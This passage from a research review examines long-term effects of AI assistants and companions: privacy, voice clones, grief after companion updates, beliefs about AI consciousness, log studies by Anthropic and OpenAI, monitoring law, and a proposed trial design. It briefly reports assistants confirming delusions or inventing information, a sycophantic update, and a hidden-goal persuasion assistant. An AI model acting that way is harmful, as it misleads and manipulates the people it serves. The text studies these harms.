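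The effect of disclosure therefore depends heavily on what the assistant stores and for how long, which companies control. If the assistant kept each fact for only four weeks, its store would peak at about 34 facts in the fourth week and then shrink as the user disclosed less. Deleting facts would be a problem for people who rely on an assistant to remember an allergy or a long project. But memory did not make the assistant more engaging or helpful in the UK trial, so its benefits for short, casual conversations may not justify keeping everything.

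### Collecting sensitive data to study its loss

One objection to following people to study privacy loss is that the study creates the same risk it investigates. A researcher who collects a year of someone's conversations acquires a detailed profile of that person and creates another copy that could leak. With camera glasses, the researcher might also acquire footage of hundreds of strangers, and the participant cannot consent for them.

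The objection is strong against studies that collect everything, but researchers can answer many questions without the raw data. To study how personal information accumulates, they could have software on a participant's own device count the kinds of personal detail the assistant holds and send back only the total, without specifics such as the participant's street or medicines. If participants guessed the number first, researchers could also learn how far people underestimate it.

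This protects participants but makes the results harder to check. If the software mistakes a character in a short story for the user's husband, nobody on the research team will see the error. Researchers could estimate the error rate beforehand on invented conversations, or ask a few volunteers to review their own results.

Diaries offer a similar compromise for glasses. Bhardwaj and colleagues could learn about wearers' habits and worries from written accounts and interviews, without storing images of strangers' faces. But wearers can describe only the bystanders they noticed, and cannot know how many bystanders failed to notice the glasses. A researcher could measure that by having an actor wear the glasses in front of volunteers who have agreed to some recording but do not know when it will happen.

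People who care most about privacy may refuse to take part in studies. In the trial of a two-week break from ChatGPT, only about half of the paid participants shared their usage records. If the people who refuse disclose less to assistants than those who agree, a study of shared logs will overstate how much the average user reveals. Some people may also refuse because they have disclosed something painful, in which case the study would miss some of the most serious cases.

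## Identity confusion: companions that change and voices that imitate

The term "identity confusion" covers three problems. People can be wrong about who is speaking, as when a father mistakes a cloned voice for his daughter's. They can also become confused about what they are talking to, for example when they decide that a chatbot is conscious or feel that an update has turned their companion into someone else. A person who drafts every message with an assistant may also lose track of which words and opinions are their own.

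There is much less long-term evidence on any of these problems than on dependence. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a review of 37 studies of companion chatbots and a meta-analysis of 21 papers on loneliness, and several randomised trials have tracked loneliness or attachment for weeks. The main evidence on identity confusion from a randomised trial comes from a few questions in the UK relationship trial.

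### Cloned voices

In January 2024, tens of thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call telling them not to vote in the state's primary. Someone had used ElevenLabs, a commercial voice-cloning service, to make the call in President Biden's voice. For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) used the same service to clone the voices of 220 people from two recordings each.

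In one experiment, 304 listeners heard pairs of short clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers did not tell them that some of the voices were artificial.

| Pair of clips | Judged to be the same person (median) |
|---|---|
| Two real clips of one speaker | 100% |
| A real clip and a clone of the same speaker | 83% |
| Real clips of two speakers with similar voices | 11% |

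Another 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They recognised 61% of the clones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and wrongly called about a third of the real voices artificial. They did slightly better with longer clips. Cloning may have improved since the experiment.

The evidence on how well people detect fake videos is mixed. Barrington and colleagues cite some studies in which people did only slightly better than chance with videos of people talking, and a large study of fabricated political speeches in which participants were right at least 80% of the time.

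The listeners in these voice experiments did not know the speakers, whereas a father knows his daughter's voice well. *Familiarity and task context shape the use of acoustic information* tested whether familiarity helps, using recordings of real people rather than clones. With calm speech, listeners who knew the voices were right 81% of the time, compared with 69% for those who did not. Familiar listeners mistook two different speakers for one person in about 10% of cases, compared with 19% for unfamiliar listeners. With highly expressive speech, these errors rose to 26% and 34%, and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. A fraudulent call from a "daughter" in tears is more like the expressive recordings, so knowing her voice may help a father less in such a call than it would with calm speech.

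*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that clones may be less convincing to partners and close friends, and that everyday exposure to AI speech might make people better at recognizing it, but its experiments tested neither idea. Each of these studies tested its listeners once, and nobody seems to have retested the same people after months of talking to AI voices to see whether they had become better at spotting clones or had stopped listening for them.

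A developer can learn a good deal about the danger of voice imitation before release, as OpenAI did when it tested whether GPT-4o would imitate users' voices. But users can feel that a familiar companion has become someone else only after they have a history with it.

### An update as a natural experiment

Replika is an app that offers users an AI friend or partner. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic roleplay for users everywhere, without warning them. Companions that had flirted with users now answered "let's change the subject". In late March, the company let people who had joined before February return to the earlier version.

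Researchers call such an event a natural experiment because something outside their control changes conditions for many people at once, at a time those people did not choose. A release test could not have reproduced this one. It required people who had spent months or years forming a relationship, and an ethics board would be unlikely to let researchers take a partner away to see what happened. An auditor could have found that the new version was colder, but not how existing users would react.

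For *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) collected 12,793 posts that 3,784 people wrote in Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. They used software to classify the emotions in each post and searched for phrases such as "I feel alone".

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
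| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning refunds | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The researchers used two comparisons to check whether forums turn more negative every February or after any update. The daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points around the February 2023 update but fell by 1 point over the same weeks of 2022, a difference of 12 points that the season does not explain. Around a different Replika update in June 2023, the share fell by 4 points, a difference of 15 points from the February change.

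The researchers also read 100 of the posts that the software had labelled sad. Of these, 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 tied it to losing the companion altogether. Many apparently joyful posts turned out to be jokes, irony or nostalgia.

These results are strong evidence that the update upset the forum communities, but weaker evidence about individuals. The number of posts quadrupled, so many of the later ones may have come from people who had kept quiet before. The analysis does not show whether any particular person became sadder. Some of the anger was about money. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that the posts alone cannot establish causation.

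### Measuring grief

The researchers asked 120 Replika users to imagine that various things no longer existed. They had participants rate their expected disappointment and frustration first, so that they would not use the questions about grief to express irritation. Participants then rated how far they agreed that they would mourn the loss and that life would have less meaning. Expected mourning averaged 64 out of 100 for Replika, 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet. Expected disappointment was no greater for Replika than for a favourite app or car, so mourning seems to be a separate reaction. But these were predictions by enthusiasts recruited through the company's official forums.

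Two further experiments could test cause and effect, because chance decided which update each person imagined. The participants used a variety of companion apps.

| Imagined update | Expected mourning, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|
| **Experiment with 320 people** | |
| No change | 8 |
| The companion turns cold | 51 |
| The companion turns cold, but users can go back | 39 |
| **Experiment with 302 people** | |
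| No change | 14 |
| The companion understands language better | 21 |
| The companion also talks to 8,000 other users and loves 600 of them | 40 |

Even a technical improvement could therefore cause some grief. Letting people go back to the old version reduced the mourning but did not remove it. When nothing had changed, the offer to go back raised mourning from 8 to 16, perhaps because people suspected a hidden difference. A company could survey its users in a similar way before an update, although people may not predict their own reactions well.

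### Replika and GPT-5 compared

In September 2026, De Freitas and his colleagues published a larger analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*. According to *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), the analysis covered 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates, the one at Replika and OpenAI's August 2025 replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5, which many users found colder. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forum. Among posts expressing the loss of an attachment, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health.

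The size of the Replika increase depends on the analysis. By the counts in the 2024 paper, 25% of posts were negative before the update and 38% after it, a rise roughly half as large as in the later study. The smaller reaction to GPT-5 may reflect ChatGPT's more general purpose, but OpenAI had also announced its update in advance. De Freitas told Boles that Reddit users probably react more extremely than the average person, and that the study measured language rather than clinical symptoms.

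Other researchers have found similar distress. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* reports on an analysis of 1,482 posts from a campaign to keep GPT-4o, in which users described losing the model much as people describe a friend's death. OpenAI made the model available again in response to the campaign. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), based on 13 interviews, 43 survey responses and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments, found that people try to preserve a companion through an update by writing instructions for its behaviour or moving it to another AI system.

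Users can feel this kind of grief without holding a false belief. Scientific American describes users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down, who grieved although they knew the chatbot was not a real person. Replika's users were also right that their companions had changed. *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, a summary of research from the MIT Media Lab, describes some users who believe that the old companion still exists but is trapped, which is a much clearer case of identity confusion than sadness at an update.

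*Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of companions that had changed or disappeared, or that users feared losing. Most relied on interviews, forum posts or a single survey, so the review could draw no conclusions about causes. One study interviewed people repeatedly, but it had only 25 participants. Some users responded to a disruption by spending more time with other people, so not all the reactions were harmful.

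A study described in Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* followed individuals for longer. It compared the Reddit posts of nearly 2,000 Replika users in the year before and the year after they first mentioned the app, and found more signs of loneliness and depression in the later posts. But it didn't measure what users thought their companion was.

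### Beliefs about what the assistant is

Participants in the UK relationship trial did answer questions about what they thought they were talking to and what they believed about AI in general. Those with warm assistants saw them more as friends, and were more inclined to think of AI as conscious, than those with cold assistants. The table shows the differences between the two groups' answers on scales from 0 to 100.

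| Belief | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| AI seems conscious in conversation | +11.0 |
| AI really is conscious and has feelings | +4.9 |

Most participants still saw the assistant as a tool and doubted that AI was truly conscious. The warm and cold assistants were the same model with different steering, so people who became more inclined to believe in AI consciousness were responding to the assistant's manner, not to greater ability. Conversations about emotional subjects and memory of earlier sessions also each made AI seem more conscious by about 5 points.

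People who had only one conversation showed no significant shift in belief about real consciousness (+0.9). Kirk and colleagues conclude that people need repeated exposure before they generalise from one assistant to AI as a whole. But the single-session group answered a month later, so a small effect could have faded, as with interest in AI companionship. A one-week study would have been long enough to detect the change in whether people saw their own assistant as a friend or a tool.

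The trial included only adults. *Chatbots blurring lines between humans and software, researchers warn* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the psychologist Sherry Turkle has interviewed parents whose children are convinced that a person is inside the computer or phone. These parents' accounts do not show how common the belief is or how long it lasts.

In rare cases, an adult may act on a much stronger false belief. In April 2025, Micky Small, a 54-year-old writer in Los Angeles, went to a beach at sunset to meet another writer called Aven, who never came. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* includes Small among ChatGPT users who have described delusions involving the chatbot. One person's account can show that this happens, but not how often or what else contributed. A trial of 2,000 people having short, supervised conversations could easily include no such case.

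### Whether these bonds are attachments

Saying that someone is attached or addicted to a chatbot is a stronger claim than saying that they enjoy its company. A person can attribute thoughts to a chatbot, talk to it every day and feel comforted by it without being attached in the psychological sense.

The review of 12 studies that Dolan reported in December 2026 distinguished meaningful bonds from attachment and addiction. It found such bonds but no proof of the other two. The clinical psychologist Onour Impram and colleagues looked at what each study had measured instead of accepting its labels. They also treated physical robots separately from chatbots, because sharing a room with a machine may affect people differently from exchanging messages with one.

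The review has its own weaknesses. The records of the original literature search did not survive, so the authors had to verify each study again, and they do not present the 12 as a complete set. Two of the studies had not been peer reviewed. The review also interprets the studies one by one, without pooling their results.

De Freitas, by contrast, argues that attachment theory is the right framework for these relationships, in a paper described in HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*. The two positions are compatible, because a theory can suit a subject before anyone has tested it fully. The update studies provide evidence of distress at separation, one of the four signs of attachment. They do not show that people use a companion as a secure base from which to explore the world, or that people have lost control of their use.

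### Losing track of one's own views

Hardly anyone has measured whether people lose their sense of which thoughts and words are theirs. *Futuring Social Assemblages*, the design study with 24 participants, concluded that social AI can threaten a user's agency and identity. Teixeira, Shergill and Laban (2026) argue in *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks* that habits people form with language models carry over into their interactions with each other. Both are reasons to investigate, but neither establishes how often people experience this confusion or whether it grows with use.

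In the eight-week persuasion experiment, an assistant with a hidden goal barely changed people's opinions, which is slightly and indirectly reassuring. But someone whose opinion of basic income hasn't changed can still be unable to say which parts of a wedding speech were their own idea. Losing track of this may also be hard to distinguish from a benefit, since a woman writing in her third language might feel that an assistant finally lets her sound like herself.

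To tell the difference, researchers would need examples of how a person wrote and argued before using AI regularly, as well as the person's own judgement of the change. Old emails and school essays could supply some of this evidence for adults, but not for children who have written with an assistant from the start.

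## Conversation logs and duties to monitor after release

A trial of a thousand people may include nobody who comes to believe that people are conspiring against them after talking to a chatbot. AI companies can look for such rare cases in their records of many millions of conversations. Anthropic has used its records to count risky conversations, and OpenAI has used its own to follow heavy users for three months.

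### How Anthropic counted risky conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025, to find out how often a conversation might disempower someone. They define a conversation as disempowering if it moves a person towards false beliefs, value judgements that do not reflect the person's own values, or actions that go against those values.

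Suppose a woman is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into putting jobs ahead of wildlife, or write a public comment for her that misstates her position. Losing a skill does not by itself count as this kind of harm, since a sailor who relies on GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars can still see the world accurately and act on his values.

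Transcripts rarely reveal what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will have one of these effects. They looked for three kinds:

- **Reality distortion:** in severe cases, the assistant confirms a delusion or makes up information.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user leaves moral judgements to the assistant, for example by asking it whether a partner is a bad person.
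- **Action distortion:** the user lets the assistant make personal decisions or write personal messages, in severe cases across many areas of life.

Language models analysed the private chats so that people would not have to read them. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then followed written guidelines to rate each kind of risk in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe, and described what had happened. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group without details that could identify anyone.

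The researchers compared the ratings with human ratings on a test set, and more than 95% were within one level. This standard is lenient because a moderate case rated as severe would still count as a match. Even a small error rate can also distort estimates of something rare. If Opus wrongly rated one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

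| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for reality distortion | 0.076% |
| Severe vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis | About 0.3% |
| Signs that reality distortion had actually occurred | 0.048% |
| Signs that action distortion had actually occurred | 0.018% |

Severe potential for the other two kinds of distortion was rarer, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Even at these low rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

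The risk also depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. For software development, which made up around 40% of use, the figure was less than 1%. An average over all conversations is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone who mainly discusses their marriage.

The logs contained some evidence of actual harm. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, and many regretted it. The summary of this group includes remarks such as "it wasn't me", which are some of the little evidence available that people can lose track of their own voice. By contrast, most people who had adopted a false belief expressed no regret. The researchers think they missed many cases, because regret appears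 in a log only if the person returns to the same conversation to express it.

### A rising rate and higher ratings

Anthropic keeps most conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that people had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

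The rise roughly coincided with the release of the models Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued over several months, so the release alone does not explain it. Personal subjects became more common, but the rate also rose within the riskiest subjects. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. For example, as models make fewer mistakes, programmers have less reason to complain about broken code, so personal conversations become a larger share of rated conversations.

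Even within one subject, the rate can rise without any user changing. In the invented example below, all the conversations are about relationships. Some users want occasional advice, perhaps about a birthday present, and others are in the middle of a crisis.

| | Flagged conversations, occasional advice | Flagged conversations, crisis | Flagged overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 9 of 900 (1%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 2.9% |
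| December | 7 of 700 (1%) | 60 of 300 (20%) | 6.7% |

The overall rate more than doubles because people in crisis account for more of the conversations. Researchers would have to follow the same people to learn whether anyone's own conversations had become riskier. Anthropic's main sample has the same limitation. Its 1.5 million conversations included about 1,140 with severe potential for reality distortion, which could have come from 1,140 people with one each or from 114 people with ten each.

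Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and this held for all three kinds. Users similarly approved of OpenAI's sycophantic update in the A/B test. Ratings were also above average when people had adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on advice or accepted a judgement that they later regretted. A company can therefore use ratings to detect only the harms that users recognise.

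People rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious assistant. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program developers use in training to predict which answers people will favour. They used 360 invented prompts designed to tempt an assistant into disempowering answers. Choosing the answers the model rated highest did not make disempowering answers much more or less common. Training on preferences may therefore neither remove the problem nor make it much worse.

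### OpenAI's three months with heavy voice users

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes research that counted conversations and followed people as they used ChatGPT however they liked. The paper also covers the four-week trial of text and voice that OpenAI ran with MIT.

The researchers studied heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's feature for live spoken conversation. Starting in late 2024, they added each day's 1,000 heaviest users to a group and kept them in it. They then analysed three months of use by the group's members who held more than 80% of their conversations in English, about 6,000 people.

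OpenAI used a language model to answer up to 25 questions about each conversation, such as whether the user had sought support or the assistant had used a pet name. OpenAI stored the answers under an internal user number and did not keep the conversations for the study. It could therefore see whether a person's use was becoming more emotional without having anyone read the conversations.

Most of these signs of emotion appeared in less than 1% of conversations, or never, for most heavy users. The signs appeared regularly only among the top tenth of users, and for a few people in more than half of their conversations.

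For each user, the researchers calculated the daily share of conversations that contained a given sign, then fitted a straight line to the results. Someone who sought support in one in ten conversations at first and four in ten by the end would have a rising line. Most users' lines were flat or falling, but a small group's rose. Phang and colleagues concluded that users' behaviour did not change much overall. They could not tell whether the small group was responding to ChatGPT or to life events, such as a bereavement.

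The method may have missed some changes. The researchers fitted lines only for people with at least 14 days of use, which excluded roughly half of the heavy users, including any who soon stopped using ChatGPT. People also entered the group on a day of unusually heavy use. If someone talked to ChatGPT for hours after a breakup and then recovered, their line would fall even if months of use had no effect.

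OpenAI also surveyed users in mid-November 2024 and received 4,076 responses, 1,743 from heavy users and 2,333 from randomly chosen voice users. The two groups gave broadly similar answers, though heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes in its voice or personality. Only a minority of either group considered it a friend.

Each person answered the survey only once, so it does not show whether anyone's feelings changed. The invitation appeared only on ChatGPT's website, while voice mode was at first available only on phones, so the most dedicated voice users may never have seen the invitation. The researchers could compare survey answers with conversations for only about 400 people. Among them, those who called ChatGPT a friend had more emotional conversations.

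### What logs add to trials, and what they miss

Logs are much better than trials for finding rare cases. The MIT and OpenAI trial produced 31,857 conversations. At the rate Anthropic found, about 24 of them would have had severe potential for reality distortion. That is an average of fewer than three in each of the trial's nine groups, too few for any comparison between the groups to detect a difference.

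Logs also record what people do when nobody pays them or tells them how long to talk. But because people choose how they use the product, it is hard to identify causes from logs. In OpenAI's preliminary analysis of 398,707 ordinary conversations, most signs of emotion were three to ten times as common in voice as in text. In the company's trial, which randomly assigned who used voice, text conversations contained more signs of emotion. The most likely explanation is that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. Someone with only the logs could easily have concluded that voice makes people more emotional.

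A company also sees only what happens on its own service. If a woman stops using a companion app, the company cannot tell from its log whether she made new friends, moved to a rival app or became too ill to use her phone. Someone who spends an hour a day with each of three chatbots looks like a moderate user to all three companies. Surveys can fill some of these gaps if they reach people who have left as well as those who still log in.

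Outside researchers cannot check analyses of records that only the company holds. Both teams published the instructions they gave their models, so others can apply the same ratings to other chatbots if they can obtain the conversations.

### Data donation

Researchers can get conversation logs by asking users for them. Most people can download at least some of their old chats and share them, a practice known as data donation. *AI-Wrapped* (Fang, Karny and colleagues, 2026) describes a website that collects such donations in exchange for an entertaining summary of the person's year with AI, modelled on Spotify's annual listening summaries.

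Participants upload their history from ChatGPT, Claude or both. Software removes names and other identifying details, and people can delete anything they would rather not share. An OpenAI language model then analyses the user's side of the conversations, which OpenAI has agreed not to retain. The researchers keep only the analysis, which includes details such as the user's favourite topics, communication style, and good and bad habits.

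Between December 2025 and February 2026, 82 American adults contributed 48,495 conversations from 2025, an average of 591 each. The researchers recruited them through social media, and the sample did not represent the population well, since 72% were under 35 and two-thirds had a university degree.

The website reports that 73% of participants showed signs of relying too much on AI to manage their emotional and working lives. This is not a trustworthy estimate of how common the problem is, because the software listed three "red flags" for every participant and would have done so even for someone with entirely healthy habits. It also listed three "green flags" for everyone, and 55% of participants were in both the largest group of red flags and the largest group of green ones.

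The analysis treated each person's year as a whole, so it does not show change over time either, although a future analysis could use the dates on the chats to do so. Unlike a company's logs, donated histories can combine several services, and researchers can ask donors about the rest of their lives.

The main difficulty is persuading people to take part. Fang and colleagues found that exporting chats ranged "from cumbersome to impossible", depending on the company. Participants also worried about being judged, even though names were deleted and they were promised that their chats would not be kept. Some were surprised by how much they had disclosed, and some wanted help to change their habits. Showing people a summary of their chats could therefore change the behaviour that researchers hope to follow, so researchers would do well to collect the old chats first.

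### What the law requires

Companies ran both of the large studies voluntarily. Laws in the European Union and California require some monitoring after release, but they don't require companies to follow their users over time.

*Article 72* of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse relevant data on each system throughout its lifetime, so that they can correct problems. HaystackID's *Council Clears the AI Act Rewrite as the Enforcement Clock Keeps Ticking* lists hiring, credit scoring, biometric identification and education among the high-risk uses. AI that serves as a safety component in a product such as a medical device is also high-risk. An ordinary assistant or companion app does not become high-risk merely because people confide in it every day.

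The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. For uses such as hiring, they now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI in regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. The regulation did not expressly postpone the monitoring duty, so Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats that duty as having applied to AI in some regulated products since 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until the later dates, so the duty probably has little practical effect before then.

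Systems already on the market when the rules take effect will be exempt unless their providers significantly change the design, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The new regulation also dropped a proposed binding template for what a monitoring plan must contain. The European Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. That guidance could recommend measuring effects on people, but a company could probably satisfy the duty by tracking errors and complaints.

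The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), also known as SB 243, applies to the products that most concern researchers who study dependence. It covers chatbots that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts simple voice-controlled speakers and bots used only for purposes such as customer service. A general assistant that remembers its users might well be covered, since people do not use it only for work.

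The governor signed the law on 13 October 2025. From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must state how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year and describe their procedures for handling users' suicidal thoughts. The reports may not include any other information or anything that identifies users.

| | EU AI Act, Article 72 | California, SB 243 |
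|---|---|---|
| Who must monitor | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Operators of companion chatbots |
| Main dates | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Annual reports from 1 July 2027 |
| What they must record or report | Relevant data on the system in use | Crisis referrals and safety procedures |
| Must they measure outcomes in users? | Not expressly | Only suicidal thoughts |
| Must they follow the same users over time? | No | No |

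The California law comes closer to requiring a measurement of users, because operators must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". The Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* points out that the law does not say which methods are suitable. The reports will also be hard to interpret. If an operator's referrals rise from 10,000 to 15,000, the operator may have more users, better detection or more users in distress, and a single person may account for dozens of referrals. Regular audits by independent third parties might have helped to explain such numbers. An earlier version of the bill required them, according to an analysis by the California Legislature, but the final law does not.

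### Stating what the evidence covers

Li and colleagues, who proposed the Trajectory Neglect Thesis, want companies to state what their safety evidence covers: which outputs and patterns of conversation they tested, which people they studied and for how long, and which version and settings those people used. For products that offer regular personal advice or companionship, the evidence would have to address sustained use.

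Such a statement could be short. For GPT-4o's voice, OpenAI could have written that it tested political persuasion on about 3,800 people in certain US states, who each heard one clip or had one conversation and were surveyed again a week later. It would also have had to write that it had not followed anyone to study emotional reliance. A buyer or regulator could then see the gap without reading the whole system card.

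Long studies cost money and delay useful products, which is a good reason not to require companies to finish one before every release. It is a much weaker objection to Li and colleagues' proposal, because a company can describe its existing evidence in an afternoon. They do not ask for proof that every long-term harm is absent, and they accept that companies can try reversible safeguards while better evidence develops. For instance, a companion app could launch with limited memory and extend it if users who had the app for six months were doing well.

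A duty to disclose would not by itself produce studies, and companies might choose to study the people least likely to be harmed. Li and colleagues therefore also want independent researchers to have access to evidence about repeated use. To protect users' privacy, they would limit how much data is collected for this purpose and how long it is kept.

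## How to design a study that could find these harms

Suppose a company sells an assistant that people can talk to, show things through a camera, and rely on to remember earlier conversations. Researchers want to know whether six months of ordinary use harms anyone. Mitchell and colleagues, who surveyed the available methods in August 2026, suggest treating a model as an intervention and measuring its effects on people. They also recommend combining methods, because each has gaps. A field trial partly does this, because researchers randomly assign people a version of the assistant, as in an experiment, but people use it at home and at work for their own purposes. The trial described here is invented, though many of its parts come from real studies.

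### Stating the harm in advance

A person's life changes in many ways over six months, so researchers who start looking for harm afterwards will probably find some. Li and colleagues want researchers to specify what would count as an adverse change, and why. For example, increased trust is harmful if people accept more wrong answers, but not in itself, since it makes sense to trust an accurate assistant.

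Researchers also need to measure similar outcomes separately. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) distinguishes persuasion (a shift in attitude) from reliance (following the AI's advice in a decision). For example, a man may say he distrusts the assistant but still take the medicine it recommends.

| Outcome | Change that would count as harm | Measure of behaviour | Self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | People accept more wrong answers | Errors accepted without checking in a monthly paid quiz | Willingness to act on the assistant's advice |
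| Emotional dependence | People feel they need the assistant and are distressed without it | Attempts to open it during a planned two-day pause | Distress and felt need |
| Persuasion | Opinions drift towards positions the assistant favours | How people divide a small bonus between charities | Views on a fixed list of policies |
| Privacy loss | The assistant holds more than people know or want | Personal facts stored, compared with the number people guess | Which of those facts they would have wanted it to keep |

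The researchers would publish this plan before enrolling anyone, and name one main measure for each outcome.

### Behaviour and self-report

A questionnaire alone can miss changes in people's behaviour, because people do not always notice these changes themselves. In the five-day trial of personalised models, Akbulut and colleagues found that people whose model had memory did not describe their conversations as more intimate than other people did. But the logs suggested that people whose model had memory increased the number of personal details they shared faster from one session to the next.

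The same team tested reliance by asking participants to list unusual uses for a household object. The AI offered some impossible suggestions. Participants believed that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible uses, so accepting an impossible suggestion seemed to cost them money, although everyone received the full bonus. The quiz in the invented trial works similarly. The assistant gets some questions wrong, and participants can either accept its answers or spend time checking them.

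Researchers still need questionnaires to measure feelings, because logs don't capture them reliably. Mitchell and colleagues warn against assuming that someone who never mentions distress to a chatbot feels none. They also describe attempts to have a model estimate psychological scores from a person's messages, but consider these estimates weak substitutes for questionnaires until researchers validate them.

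A questionnaire can also be a poor match for the participants if most of them score near the bottom, because a serious problem in a few people then barely changes the average. Fang and colleagues found that people in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged only 1.45 on the five-point scale for emotional dependence after a week of use. Researchers should therefore also report how many people exceed a high score chosen in advance.

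### Whom to recruit

Velez and colleagues recruited registered voters by email, then randomised only those who had been active enough on the platform. Volunteers selected this way may be keener on AI than other people. Researchers can check for this by comparing them with the people who declined, if the mailing list includes details such as age.

The trial should include newcomers and people who have used assistants for years, since a break from ChatGPT seemed to help long-time users more. It should also include enough people who live alone or feel lonely to analyse them separately. Li and colleagues caution that poorly designed subgroup analyses produce unreliable findings, so the researchers should choose a few subgroups before they see any results.

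To study bystanders, the researchers would ask each participant to invite one adult from their home or workplace. These adults would consent separately and answer their own questions, such as whether they can tell when the camera is on and whether they have stopped discussing certain things nearby. If two people in one home wanted to use the assistant, the researchers should randomly assign the whole household to one version. Otherwise, someone in a text group might regularly hear the assistant's voice at home.

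### What chance decides

The trial varies two features, voice and memory, which gives four groups: text without memory, text with memory, voice without memory, and voice with memory. Everyone in these groups can use the camera. This is a factorial design, and its advantage is that every participant counts in both the comparison of voice with text and the comparison of memory with no memory.

Each comparison should change only one thing. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, the voice versions also had different personalities. In the proposed study, the model would write every reply under the same instructions, and the app would either display the words or read them aloud.

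The effect of memory also has to be separated from the effect of the model's instructions. In Akbulut and colleagues' trial, people in the memory group were less receptive to advice than the control group after the first session (*d* = 0.35), when the model had nothing to remember. The researchers suspect the instructions caused this difference, because only the groups with personal information used a model that was told to personalise its replies. In the invented trial, both groups would get the same instructions, and only the contents of the memory would differ.

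Random assignment can still produce uneven groups by chance. Zhao and colleagues reduced this risk by sorting people into blocks by how heavily they used ChatGPT and how long they had held an account, then assigning them at random within each block.

### The comparison group and the timetable

A fifth group would wait six months before getting the assistant. Loneliness and socialising with other people both fell slightly during the MIT and OpenAI trial, but without such a group Fang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot caused either change.

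The waiting group cannot rate its trust in an assistant it has never used, so the group given the text-only version without memory would serve as the comparison for trust and dependence. Some people on the waiting list will also use other AI products. The researchers should record this use but not adjust for it or for time spent with the assistant, because group assignment may have affected both. The trial would then estimate the effect of giving this assistant to people who may already use others.

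The study begins with two weeks of surveys, during which no one has the assistant. People who dislike answering questions can drop out then, before random assignment, so their leaving cannot make the groups differ. Velez and colleagues instead had everyone use the platform itself during a four-week run-in, but doing that here would give the waiting group an assistant and then take it away.

Participants would take the main surveys after 1, 4, 13 and 26 weeks of use. This schedule could detect some effects that fade and others that appear only later. Between the main surveys, participants would sometimes answer short daily surveys for a week, since few people can accurately recall how many friends they saw last month.

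Researchers can also extend a trial cheaply by asking participants for permission to contact them again. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed up with participants about a year after a five-week experiment to find out what predicted problematic use.

### How many people

The usual formula for comparing the averages of two equal groups is

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²,

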